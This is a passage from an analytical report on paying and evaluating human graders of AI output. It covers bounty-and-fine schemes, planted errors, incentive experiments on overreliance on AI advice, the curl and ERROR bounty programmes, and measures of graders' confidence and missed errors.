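| $2,000 | 18 | 50% | $50 |

At $2,000 per error, the organisation pays an average of $50 for 18 minutes of a grader's time, which the grader values at $18. Paying for the time directly would be much cheaper if the organisation could be sure that graders spent it checking.

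Hiring someone who knows more doesn't necessarily reduce the bounty needed, because their time may be worth more. A grader who could eventually find 90% of the errors needs only $222 if their time is worth $1 a minute, but $667 if it is worth $3. The value of a grader's time, w, can also be well below their wage. A salaried grader who has to be at the desk anyway is only choosing between careful and careless reading, so a modest bounty might be enough to make them read carefully. Graders can also skim everything, then check the answers that look doubtful. If a quarter of those are wrong, the minimum bounty for checking them falls to $67.

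Much of the theory on paying checkers comes from blockchain research, where strangers' computers check one another's calculations for money. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) gives the example of a prize worth 50 times the fee for checking. If the checker thinks the chance of finding a mistake is 1 in 5,000, that prize is worth just 1% of the fee on average, so the checker has no reason to look.

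These researchers call the general problem the verifier's dilemma. If checkers catch every cheat, nobody cheats, and then the checkers have nothing to find and stop checking. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), rewarding checkers for catching cheats can't alone keep both sides honest if the reward is capped. The problem is milder in grading, because a model's mistakes usually don't depend on whether its graders are paying attention. But developers do fix mistakes, and the bounty has to grow as errors become rarer. If one answer in 200 had an error, the minimum bounty in the example above would be $3,333.

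### Four ways to pay a grader

A good payment scheme should pay graders more for reading the answers than they could earn by passing or flagging everything unread. The table shows four schemes for a grader who has 1,000 answers to grade, a d′ of 1.5, and the most profitable flagging threshold. In the last row, planted errors raise the share of wrong answers from 10% to 25%.

| Scheme | Pass everything unread | Flag everything unread | Read every answer | Gain from reading |
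| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 per correct verdict | $900 | $100 | $912 | $12 |
| $9 per hit | $0 | $900 | $900 | $0 |
| $9 per hit, $1 fine per false alarm | $0 | $0 | $492 | $492 |
| $1 per correct verdict, with planted errors | $750 | $250 | $825 | $75 |

Paying graders for accuracy barely rewards them for catching rare errors. Reading 1,000 answers earns this grader an extra $12, about a cent each. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, the extra would total less than 4 cents. A larger payment would help, but most of it would go on answers that were already right. In the search-time example, checking becomes worthwhile only at $333 per correct verdict, and a grader who passed every answer unread would then collect an average of $317 per answer.

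A bounty alone has the opposite fault. False alarms cost the grader nothing and correct passes earn nothing, so β is zero and the grader should flag everything. An organisation can discourage this by requiring graders to identify and explain each error, as the search-time calculation assumes. But graders still have no reason to hold back a long list of doubtful complaints, because any of them might earn the bounty.

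Adding a fine makes reading worthwhile, and the scheme costs the organisation $492, roughly half as much as paying for accuracy. The threshold, β, depends on the size of the fine relative to the bounty and on the error rate. With a $1 fine and a $9 bounty, β is 1 when 10% of the answers are wrong and about 5 when 2% are. The organisation therefore needs a rough idea of the error rate to set the threshold it wants.

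Graders who are paid per error earn more from reading when errors are planted, because there are more to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe TrueBit, a system that uses planted errors. They reject paying people simply to check, because nothing then ensures that they check properly. They also reject a bounty alone, because nobody will look for errors they don't expect to exist. TrueBit forces the person doing the calculation to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and pays a large jackpot to whoever catches it. Checkers learn whether an error was planted only after they have decided whether to report it.

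At that rate, a checker whose only income is jackpots needs each one to cover about a thousand checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that whoever requests a calculation would have to pay a surcharge of 5 to 50 times the calculation's cost. They add that checkers may want higher pay than the people doing the calculations, because people dislike earning money so irregularly. TrueBit also avoids the hardest part of grading, because its checkers can find any error by rerunning the calculation.

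Planting errors doesn't make checking cheaper. In the search-time model, raising the share of wrong answers from 5% to 25% cuts the minimum bounty from $333 to $67, but graders who put in the same effort collect it five times as often. Planting does make their income steadier, and it lets the organisation know for certain which reports deserve payment.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2009) shows how to use that certainty. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money. If Ann paid him regardless of what he reported, he would have no reason to lie, but he would also have no reason to count.

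If Ann rarely takes money, Bob can report "no mismatch" every night and usually get paid. In a more formal example, Rahman fixes this by making the payment larger for the rarer outcome. If 10% of answers had errors, a grader under this scheme would earn $10 for each error flagged and $1.11 for each correct answer passed. Passing everything and flagging everything would both earn $1,000 per thousand answers, while reading them with a d′ of 1.5 would earn about $1,550. The organisation has to know the right verdict on every answer it pays for, but it can mix those answers with ones it doesn't pay for and raise the payments to compensate.

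Paying graders to find planted errors fails if they can guess where those errors are. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) points out that if only a few known participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at their work. It suggests instead hiding "Easter eggs", small rewards that checkers can find only by searching properly, even in work that contains no errors. For a grader, this could be a code word placed in a source that the answer cites. Finding it would prove that the grader opened the source, but not that they noticed any misquotation of it in the answer.

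Bounties can also tempt people to create errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who submits a wrong calculation, forfeits a deposit of 10 units of currency, and then reports the error under another name to collect a bounty of 1,000. Their system, TrueBit, counters this with larger deposits. Graders who also write the prompts for an AI could similarly collect bounties by asking questions they know it gets wrong.

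### When the payer can't confirm an error

The calculations so far assume that the organisation pays for real errors and fines graders for false ones. Except for planted errors, it usually has to rely on another person to judge the reports, and that person may accept a false one. Suppose the bounty is $9, the fine is $1, and this reviewer accepts one false report in ten. A false report then earns $9 a tenth of the time and costs $1 the rest of the time, for an average of zero, so flagging everything again pays the grader best. In general, the fine works only if the reviewer accepts less than fine/(bounty + fine) of the false reports. Keeping the rate that low is harder than it sounds, because every answer the reviewer sees has already looked wrong to a grader.

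If the reviewer wrongly rejects half of the real errors that graders report, the minimum bounty in the search-time example doubles to $667. Graders will also learn which errors the reviewer recognises. A dead link is easy to prove, but a grader who reports a subtle flaw in an argument might be fined. The bounty would then discourage graders from looking for plausible errors, which the organisation most needs them to find.

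TrueBit avoids this by making disputes very easy to settle. The two sides repeatedly narrow down where they disagree until only one step of the calculation is left, and the network checks that step. If each round halves the disputed part, a calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Mathematical proofs allow something similar, since a grader can point to one false step and a referee can often confirm the objection in minutes. But if a grader complains that a report gives a misleading overall picture, there is no single step for a referee to check.

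*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the reviewer put down a deposit too, and lose it if someone successfully challenges the ruling. This gives the reviewer a reason to be careful. However, the design assumes that for any wrong result, at least one participant can find the error and demonstrate it at a reasonable cost. If neither the graders nor the reviewer can recognise an error, deposits will not expose it, however they are arranged.

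### People adjust less than the formula says

People change their threshold in response to payment, but usually by too little. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points if it was one side and one point if it was the other. The best threshold was about 0.7 away from neutral, but the typical participant moved only 0.2 to 0.3. When participants were told instead that one side was three times as likely to be right, they moved 70–80% of the way to the best threshold.

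Those participants never found out whether their answers were right, but feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem. Locke and colleagues tested ten people, including three of the study's authors, for about eight hours and told them the result of every trial. Eight of the ten still adjusted too little, and five of those eight responded significantly less to payments than to base rates. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone paid four times as much as recognising a low one. The control group's average criterion moved about a third of the way to the best one.

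If graders behaved the same way, the bounty in the first example would change their decisions much less than the formula predicts. Suppose they make three-quarters of the right adjustment for the base rate and one-third of the right adjustment for payments. The bounty would then raise the number of errors they catch from 36 to 56 and the number of false alarms from 29 to 78. Under the formula, errors caught would rise from 24 to 77. The fractions come from people judging dots and tones at a glance, so they are only a rough guide to how people grade reports.

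Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, disagree that people set their thresholds badly. They paid people to look for objects in cluttered scenes and found that higher rewards for detection made up for the objects being rare. Participants' choices were close to optimal after allowing for the fact that people don't value money in proportion to the amount. For example, someone who values $9 only four times as much as $1 should respond to a $9 reward as if it were $4. Which explanation is right matters more for psychology than for the organisation, which has to pay more than the simple formula suggests in either case. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also reports that rewards reduce misses of rare targets, but expresses doubt that airports or hospitals could afford them.

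Some people may also find it hard to ignore their own impression of an item, even when that impression is worthless. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which participants had little or no useful memory to go on and one type of mistake was much worse than the other. They could have avoided the worse mistake by nearly always giving the safe answer. In the first experiment they still made it at least 25% of the time on average, despite being told off after each one, and they did about as badly in the second, where it cost them money. A grader who finds an answer convincing may pass it even when the bounty makes flagging it the better choice.

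Whether effort raises sensitivity is less certain. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. The researchers falsely told 20 of them that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These 20 missed fewer cancers than 20 people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion fell, and their d′ didn't change significantly. No money depended on the results, but a bounty could easily have the same effect, making graders keener to avoid misses without making them better at telling errors from correct work.

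A grader checking a report has more ways to improve sensitivity through effort, such as redoing a calculation or opening a source. But people don't always respond to incentives by searching longer. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people inspected items under different error rates and costs. They adjusted their threshold, but often fell back on a simple rule, such as always stopping after one look. A grader who reads every answer exactly once would check no more for a $2,000 bounty than for a $400 one.

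## What happened when graders were paid for accuracy or errors

An organisation can pay checkers for correct answers, for accurate ratings or for each error they find. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments with comparison groups. The evidence here on payment per error comes from two working bounty programmes, one for scientific papers and one for software.

### A bonus for accurate ratings

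The experiment closest to everyday grading is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to check single sentences from an AI's answers and offered some of the graders a bonus for accuracy. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth.

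The raters in the experiment had less training. Jain and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, from a pool chosen for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters read a short tutorial, passed a quiz and then spent an hour or more researching sentences online. In the tutorial, the researchers explained why the work mattered and asked raters to put quality before quantity. Raters earned an hourly wage, so working slowly did not reduce their pay.

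An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro first rated 1,918 sentences. The results cover the 280 it was least sure about. It got 60.5% of these right, compared with 87.7% of the full set. Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

Without AI help, raters got 67.3% of the hard sentences right with no bonus and 68.9% with one. With around 70 people in a typical group, that difference could easily be chance, and the true effect of the bonus could plausibly range from a 3-point loss to an 8-point gain.

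The bonus seemed to help on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These raters hadn't seen the AI's verdicts, so the gain didn't come from resisting bad advice. Jain and colleagues think these sentences were harder for everyone, and that the bonus made people put more effort into them. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = .049) and was one of several comparisons. Accuracy on the remaining sentences must also have fallen by about a point, since overall accuracy barely changed.

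Other raters saw the AI's reasoning and its verdict, and the bonus didn't reduce their overreliance on it. When the verdict was wrong and there was no bonus, their odds of rating the sentence correctly were about half those of people working alone. With the bonus, their odds were about a third of those of people working alone. The gap widened because the bonus helped people working alone but not those who saw a wrong verdict.

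The bonus made raters spend longer on each sentence, by about the same amount whatever help they had. They did not become reliably more accurate, which is what one would expect if they were already finding almost as much as they could.

That limit was not fixed, though. In a later wave of the study, raters from the same pool got 74.1% of the hard sentences right with no help and no bonus. On the full set, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. By then many raters had more practice from this study and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because Jain and colleagues didn't assign it at random and people who found the work difficult may have stopped signing up. Still, the gain was several times larger than the gain from the bonus.

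Changing what raters saw also affected accuracy more than paying them did. Without a bonus, raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, six points more than people working alone. With a bonus, accuracy was 72.4%. By the last wave, the quotations no longer helped. Showing practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and how confident it was, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

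The design of the bonus may have weakened its effect. Raters completed about 14 ratings an hour. If the bonus depends on one hour's work, a rater who gets 67% right has about an 11% chance of reaching the 80% threshold, and one who improves to 72% has about a 20% chance. The five extra percentage points are therefore worth only about 9% of an hour's pay. A rater who is already almost certain to reach 80%, or almost certain not to, gains even less by trying harder.

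### Pay for correct answers

Money had clearer effects when people answered questions themselves and could take or ignore an AI's suggestion. An early study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), asked 114 people to find the way out of large mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. A correct answer earned 1 cent for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half.

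People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents per maze than when they could earn one cent. Each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate, but the effect across the whole group was too large to be explained by chance. Working at both rates may have exaggerated the effect, because 50 cents stands out to someone who has just been earning one cent.

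Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Seeing the route reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than twice as much as the fiftyfold increase in pay did, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so people could check a suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze. In a small separate test, the line turned blue once it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

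In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people recruited online the same puzzles they had used to test time limits. About half of them earned $0.20 for each correct answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback. Shaw and Nave again set the AI to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

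| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answers, after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the AI's right answers, after consulting it | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Approximate criterion | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. Their threshold for rejecting an answer changed only slightly.

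Nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from the money, because the same people got both money and feedback. Feedback could have had a large effect by itself. Someone who copies the AI's answer and is told it was wrong learns that the AI makes mistakes, and may also notice that the obvious answers to these puzzles are wrong. An organisation can give graders this feedback only on answers it has already verified, such as ones with planted errors.

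Even with pay and feedback, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 57.7% of the time. Pay and feedback raised scores by 22 points when people had no AI, but by only 15 points when the AI was set to be wrong. Having a faulty AI available therefore lowered scores by about 19 points with pay and feedback, compared with about 12 points without them.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested pay without giving participants feedback after each question. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

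| Experiment | Correct with AI: unpaid, paid | Correct without AI: unpaid, paid | "Don't know" with AI: unpaid, paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2 (812 people) | 10%, 17% | 28%, 33% | 1%, 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 11%, 16% | 28%, 27% | 2%, 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 7%, 14% | 27%, 27% | 1%, 7% |

Pay raised the accuracy of people with the AI from 9% to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People without the AI got about 27% right even when they weren't paid, so pay recovered over a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI.

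Under the payment rules, paid participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average because they gave so many wrong answers. They could have avoided the loss by saying "I don't know" to every question. Paid participants without the AI lost only about 1 cent per question, mostly because they said "I don't know" much more often.

Pay made people consult the AI less. In Study 3, for instance, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. But consulting it less can't fully explain the improvement. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically and pay still doubled accuracy, so some people must have seen the AI's answer and overruled it.

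Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If pay had led many people to use a search engine, it should also have raised accuracy among those without the AI, but in the last two experiments it didn't. Paid participants were probably relying on what they already remembered about the films.

The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so the results don't show whether people spotted its errors or just became warier of it. A warier grader would also reject more correct answers.

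### Why the results differ

The size of the payment doesn't explain these results. A payment of ten cents a question changed how people answered film trivia, while a bonus that could double an hour's wages had little effect on the fact-checkers.

A better explanation is how much effort people were already making. Many of those answering puzzles or film questions seem to have copied the AI's answer without thinking, so a small reward for thinking could make a visible difference. The fact-checkers' only job was to check. They already spent about four minutes on each sentence, had been told to be careful, and had no reason to rush because they were paid by the hour.

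Extra effort also helps more in some tasks than in others. A grader can check a suggested maze exit by working through the maze, but may spend another two minutes researching a disputed claim and find only more web pages that don't settle it. The raters who improved most in the DeepMind study had gained experience, which probably taught them what to search for and which sources to believe.

The four studies differ in so many other ways that no single explanation is secure. The puzzle, maze and film experiments paid for each correct answer, whereas the fact-checkers had to reach a threshold. Only Shaw and Nave gave feedback throughout the paid task.

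The fact-checking result is the most relevant to organisations that employ graders, because the participants were judging real AI output. It suggests that a bonus for accuracy will do little for graders who already work conscientiously. The other experiments suggest that pay helps more with people who would otherwise put in little effort, but those people were solving problems with an AI's help, not grading its work.

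### Paying scientists to find errors

None of these experiments paid people for each error they found. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern does something close to that for published research, starting with psychology. It has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between 2024 and 2028. A reviewer gets a paper's materials, data and code, and earns a basic fee plus an amount that depends on how serious the errors are. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers can earn up to 1,000 francs per paper, with bonuses of up to 2,500.

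A reviewer who carefully checks a sound paper still earns the basic fee. But the bonus for finding errors gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate small ones, so ERROR has someone else judge how severe each error is.

The first completed review, in May 2024, shows that this kind of checking is hard even for specialists. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa that included a survey of earlier studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack checked 10% of the surveyed studies and found several minor errors, such as values Wessel had copied incorrectly, but none affected the results.

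Wessel then had his trainees check every study in the survey again. They found more errors and introduced new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same mistake somewhere and never caught it.

Other reviews have found more serious problems. In January 2025, ERROR (2025) reported that its reviewer, Will Lowe, had found a major error in a 2018 paper that linked police killings to regional racial bias. The error affected one of the paper's central conclusions, and the programme recommended that the authors seek a correction.

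These cases show that paid reviewers can find errors that journals missed, but they don't show that the bonus made reviewers look harder. ERROR has no comparison group of reviewers who get only a flat fee. Its reviewers know that their job is to look for factual mistakes, and they have data and code that journal reviewers often lack. Poldrack described the work as completely different from ordinary peer review, because he was checking whether each step was correct instead of looking for weaknesses in the design.

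ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, and it pays them too, with compensation if their work proves reliable. Authors who doubt their own results may be less likely to agree, so papers in the programme probably contain fewer errors than similar papers outside it. This matters because the programme is meant to estimate how common errors are and whether paying to find them is worth the cost (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, *ERЯOR*).

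Recruiting reviewers is a harder problem, because they have to know the subject, be able to read the code and have several days to spare. Poldrack told The Transmitter that journals already struggle to find ordinary reviewers, and that it is even harder to find people who will also examine the methods closely. Nature mentions a course meant to enlarge the pool of reviewers. When The Transmitter spoke to Poldrack and Wessel in 2024, ERROR had finished only one review and had 12 more under way. These figures don't include how many people it had approached or how many had refused.

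Both men thought that enough money could attract reviewers. Wessel imagined offering $1,000, a little over four days' pay, to a postdoctoral researcher who earns $58,000 a year. That might attract more reviewers, but the cost would limit how much they could check. If ERROR spent its whole budget on reviewers at 1,000 to 3,500 francs per paper, it could cover only about 70 to 250 papers.

Asking for corrections without paying is cheaper but may attract very few. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who now works on ERROR, once put an anonymous form online for people to report errors in his own papers. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that it brought in only one submission, though it led to a published correction. He then started offering money.

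### The end of curl's bounty

curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, had the opposite problem. Its maintainers paid for confirmed security flaws and let anyone submit a report. They had no trouble attracting reports, but far too many were worthless, and many of those came from people using AI. They ended the bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes their notice, which says the money tempted people to invent problems "in bad faith" and left the project overloaded.

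The theory of bounties predicts this when nobody is fined for a false report. AI let people write plausible reports with almost no effort, while the maintainers still had to investigate each one. The bounty had worked tolerably when each report took a person hours of work, but it became much harder to run.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, first tried other remedies. According to LWN's report on one of his talks, a form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough to stop the flood of bad reports. People could probably have avoided a fine for false reports by opening new accounts too, unless they had to pay a deposit before submitting anything.

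ERROR is less exposed to this problem because it chooses reviewers who have reputations in their field and assigns each of them a paper. An organisation that hires graders can do the same. The curl experience is a warning mainly for organisations that offer the public money for finding errors.

Stenberg's follow-up post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), casts doubt on whether removing the money fixed curl's reports. The improvement dates from March, when curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports, after finding GitHub inadequate. Since then worthless reports have stopped being a problem, even though nearly every report now involves AI. The share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities has returned to 15–16%, about the level before the AI reports began, and more of the other reports identify ordinary bugs.

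Within a few months, the bounty ended, the project switched platforms, and AI tools probably became better at finding real flaws. Any of these changes could have raised the quality of reports, and the timing fits the platform switch and the better tools at least as well as it fits the end of the bounty.

curl has recently received reports at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. The share confirmed is the same as in 2024, so reports that describe a real vulnerability and reports that don't have both more than quadrupled since then. Even at this higher quality, the maintainers examine about six reports for each vulnerability they confirm.

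People have kept looking for flaws in curl without being paid by the project. Finding one in such widely used software can build a researcher's reputation or advertise a company's AI tool. A grader who finds a wrong date in a chatbot's answer gets neither benefit, so an organisation probably can't rely on volunteers to check its routine AI output.

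## Whether graders know what they have missed

Extra time and second opinions would help more if graders could tell which of their verdicts were doubtful, because they could then recheck only those.

Graders get few signs that they have missed an error. Their confidence in a verdict rests largely on the same evidence as the verdict itself, so if a wrong answer shows nothing suspicious, they pass it with no more reason for doubt than they would have with a right one. They seldom find out later. Because false alarms come to light more often than misses, graders learn from everyday feedback that their flags are sometimes mistaken but their passes almost never are.

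### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between a grader's stated confidence and how often they are actually right. Resolution is how far their confidence is higher on correct verdicts than on mistaken ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give formulas for both. Put all the verdicts with the same stated confidence into one group, and let Nⱼ be the number of verdicts in group j, sⱼ their stated confidence and aⱼ the share that were right. With N verdicts in total and an overall accuracy of a,

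calibration error = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(sⱼ − aⱼ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(aⱼ − a)²

The three invented graders below each judge 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. Each catches 40 of the wrong answers and passes 40 of the right ones, so all three are right 80% of the time.

| Grader | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Mistakes among the 40 least confident verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
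| Ann | 80% on every verdict | 0 | 0 | 8 of 20 (40 picked at random) |
| Ben | 90% on 60 verdicts (54 right), 65% on 40 (26 right) | 0 | 0.015 | 14 of 20 |
| Cat | 99% on the 80 right verdicts, 95% on the 20 mistakes | 0.18 | 0.16 | 20 of 20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she is as confident about her 10 misses as about her 40 hits, so her ratings can't help anyone find the misses. Ben is just as well calibrated, and his ratings do help. Cat, who resembles an example in Fleming and Lau's paper, is far too confident, averaging 98%. But her ratings of 95% always go with mistakes, so anyone who noticed this could find all 20 mistakes.

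### What meta-d′ adds

Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which Krupinski and colleagues used for fracture readings, to measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ben scores 0.69, and Ann scores 0.5, which means her ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

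But this score also depends on how good people are at the task. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who is guessing can't tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. Even a grader who uses the available evidence perfectly can reach an AUC of at most about 0.66 with a d′ of 1, and about 0.86 with a d′ of 2.5 (assuming that half the answers are wrong and the grader doesn't favor either verdict). An AUC of 0.66 could therefore come from a weak grader with excellent self-knowledge or a strong grader with poor self-knowledge.

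Meta-d′ separates these cases. It is the d′ that a person with perfect self-knowledge would need to produce the observed link between confidence and accuracy, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls it the gold standard. Both graders with an AUC of 0.66 have a meta-d′ of about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by actual d′ gives 1 for the weak grader and 0.4 for the strong one, so the strong grader's confidence ratings reflect only 40% of the evidence behind the verdicts. Those ratings could become much more informative without any new knowledge, but the weak grader can improve only by learning more about the subject or checking more.

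The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero. A low ratio also doesn't show whether graders lost track of the evidence or used the rating scale inconsistently. Researchers need a confidence rating for every verdict. If they ask only once how well someone did overall, they can't distinguish a grader who overrates their performance from one who can't tell which verdicts were wrong.

### Confidence with a faulty AI

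Shaw and Nave asked participants in their first puzzle experiment to rate their overall confidence at the end. Those with access to the AI averaged 77.0% and those without it 65.3%, even though the AI was set to be wrong about half the time. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with the AI solved about 51% of the puzzles and those without it 46%. But the difference in confidence, 11.7 points, was about twice the difference in accuracy.

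Their confidence also barely reflected how often the AI had been wrong. By chance, some participants got more faulty answers than others. Each additional faulty answer should have lowered a person's score by nearly 6 points, but it lowered their confidence by only about 1 point, and that drop could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their ratings averaged 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% when it wasn't. Their confidence was about the same whether the AI was set to be right or wrong, but they solved about 74% of the puzzles when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. They were therefore overconfident by about 8 points in the first case and 44 points in the second.

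Even so, each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. That would raise a 56% chance of being right to about 61%.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that, whether the AI is right or wrong, people give half of their answers with 90% confidence and half with 74%, so average confidence is 82% in both cases. When the AI is right, 77% of the more confident answers and 71% of the less confident ones are correct. When it is wrong, the figures are 42% and 34%. More confident answers are more often correct in both cases, but a person's confidence doesn't help predict whether the AI is wrong.

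People may have been more confident about puzzles they found easy or had worked through themselves, which would help a little whatever the AI answered. A wrong answer with a neat explanation apparently felt as convincing as a right one. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people also became more confident when they had an AI that was nearly always wrong.

### Confidence when judging arguments

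In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a task closer to grading. Each person read 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. They used five-point scales to rate how logical each comment was and how confident they were in that judgement. Four groups each saw a different label for the author: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. Humans had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance.

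Average confidence was 3.86 for comments with a fallacy and 3.90 for those without. Only the group that saw no label was reliably less confident about comments with a fallacy (3.82 against 3.93). Similar confidence doesn't prove that people couldn't tell when they were wrong, because a reader can be as sure when rejecting a bad argument as when accepting a good one.

The effect of the labels is better evidence. People rated fallacious comments 3.35 for logic if they thought a human had written them and 3.37 if they thought a human had written them with AI assistance. The other three groups rated the same comments between 2.40 and 2.59. All five groups rated the sound comments about equally, so the human labels made people worse at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones, not more generous in general. The two groups that saw those labels were no less confident than the other three.

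People were less confident about hasty generalisations, which tended to fool them, than about slippery-slope arguments, which they more often marked down. They seem to have had some sense of which errors were difficult, but not of how the label was affecting them.

Graders who know they are reading an AI's work may avoid this effect. But people often submit AI-assisted reports under their own names, and a reviewer might judge those less strictly. The experiment used short comments, and expert annotators often disagree about which comments in this collection contain fallacies, so the effect may be larger or smaller in professional work.

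### Estimating how many errors remain

Graders who can't identify their misses might still be able to estimate how many there are. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) tested this with 30 software engineers at Bosch Telecom. Each engineer checked one of three pieces of code, each with 8 to 11 known defects, most or all of them planted, and then estimated what share they had found. For example, an engineer who found 15 defects and thought this was 75% of them would be implying that there were 20 in total, with five left to find.

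The median error in these implied totals was zero. The middle half of the engineers ranged from 25% too low to 21% too high, and experience made no reliable difference. El Emam and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Richard Selby, in which people checked programs by reading the code and then estimated the share of faults they had found. Their estimates correlated at 0.79 with the true share.

A modest error in estimating the total number of defects can mean a large error in estimating how many remain. Suppose a program has 12 defects and an engineer finds seven. If the engineer estimates the total at nine, which is 25% too low, they will expect to find two more defects when five remain.

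El Emam and colleagues also used the estimates to decide which code needed a second inspection. Their decisions were almost never less accurate than the usual practice of inspecting code only once, and they were much more accurate when the quality standard was strict. But most code needs a second inspection under a strict standard, so the usual practice is easy to improve on.

The engineers may have made good estimates without sensing that they had missed any particular defect. Someone who knows that code of this kind usually has about ten defects, and has found six, can work out that about four remain. One engineer who normally worked on a different platform put the total far too high, which fits this explanation. Graders who are new to a model's output don't know how many errors to expect, so their estimates may be much worse unless somebody tells them the usual error rate.

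### What two reviewers' overlap reveals

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's self-knowledge. The method comes from wildlife research, in which biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a report, another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, and so probably found about half of all the errors:

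estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four should remain.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that this formula assumes the reviewers find errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If the report also contains ten subtle errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total is 30, but the three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20. The reviewers would expect four more errors when 14 remain.

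Shared blind spots like this are common. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task tended to misjudge the same programs, and all eleven AI systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions. Both reviewers are especially likely to miss plausible errors, so the estimate will be too low for these errors.

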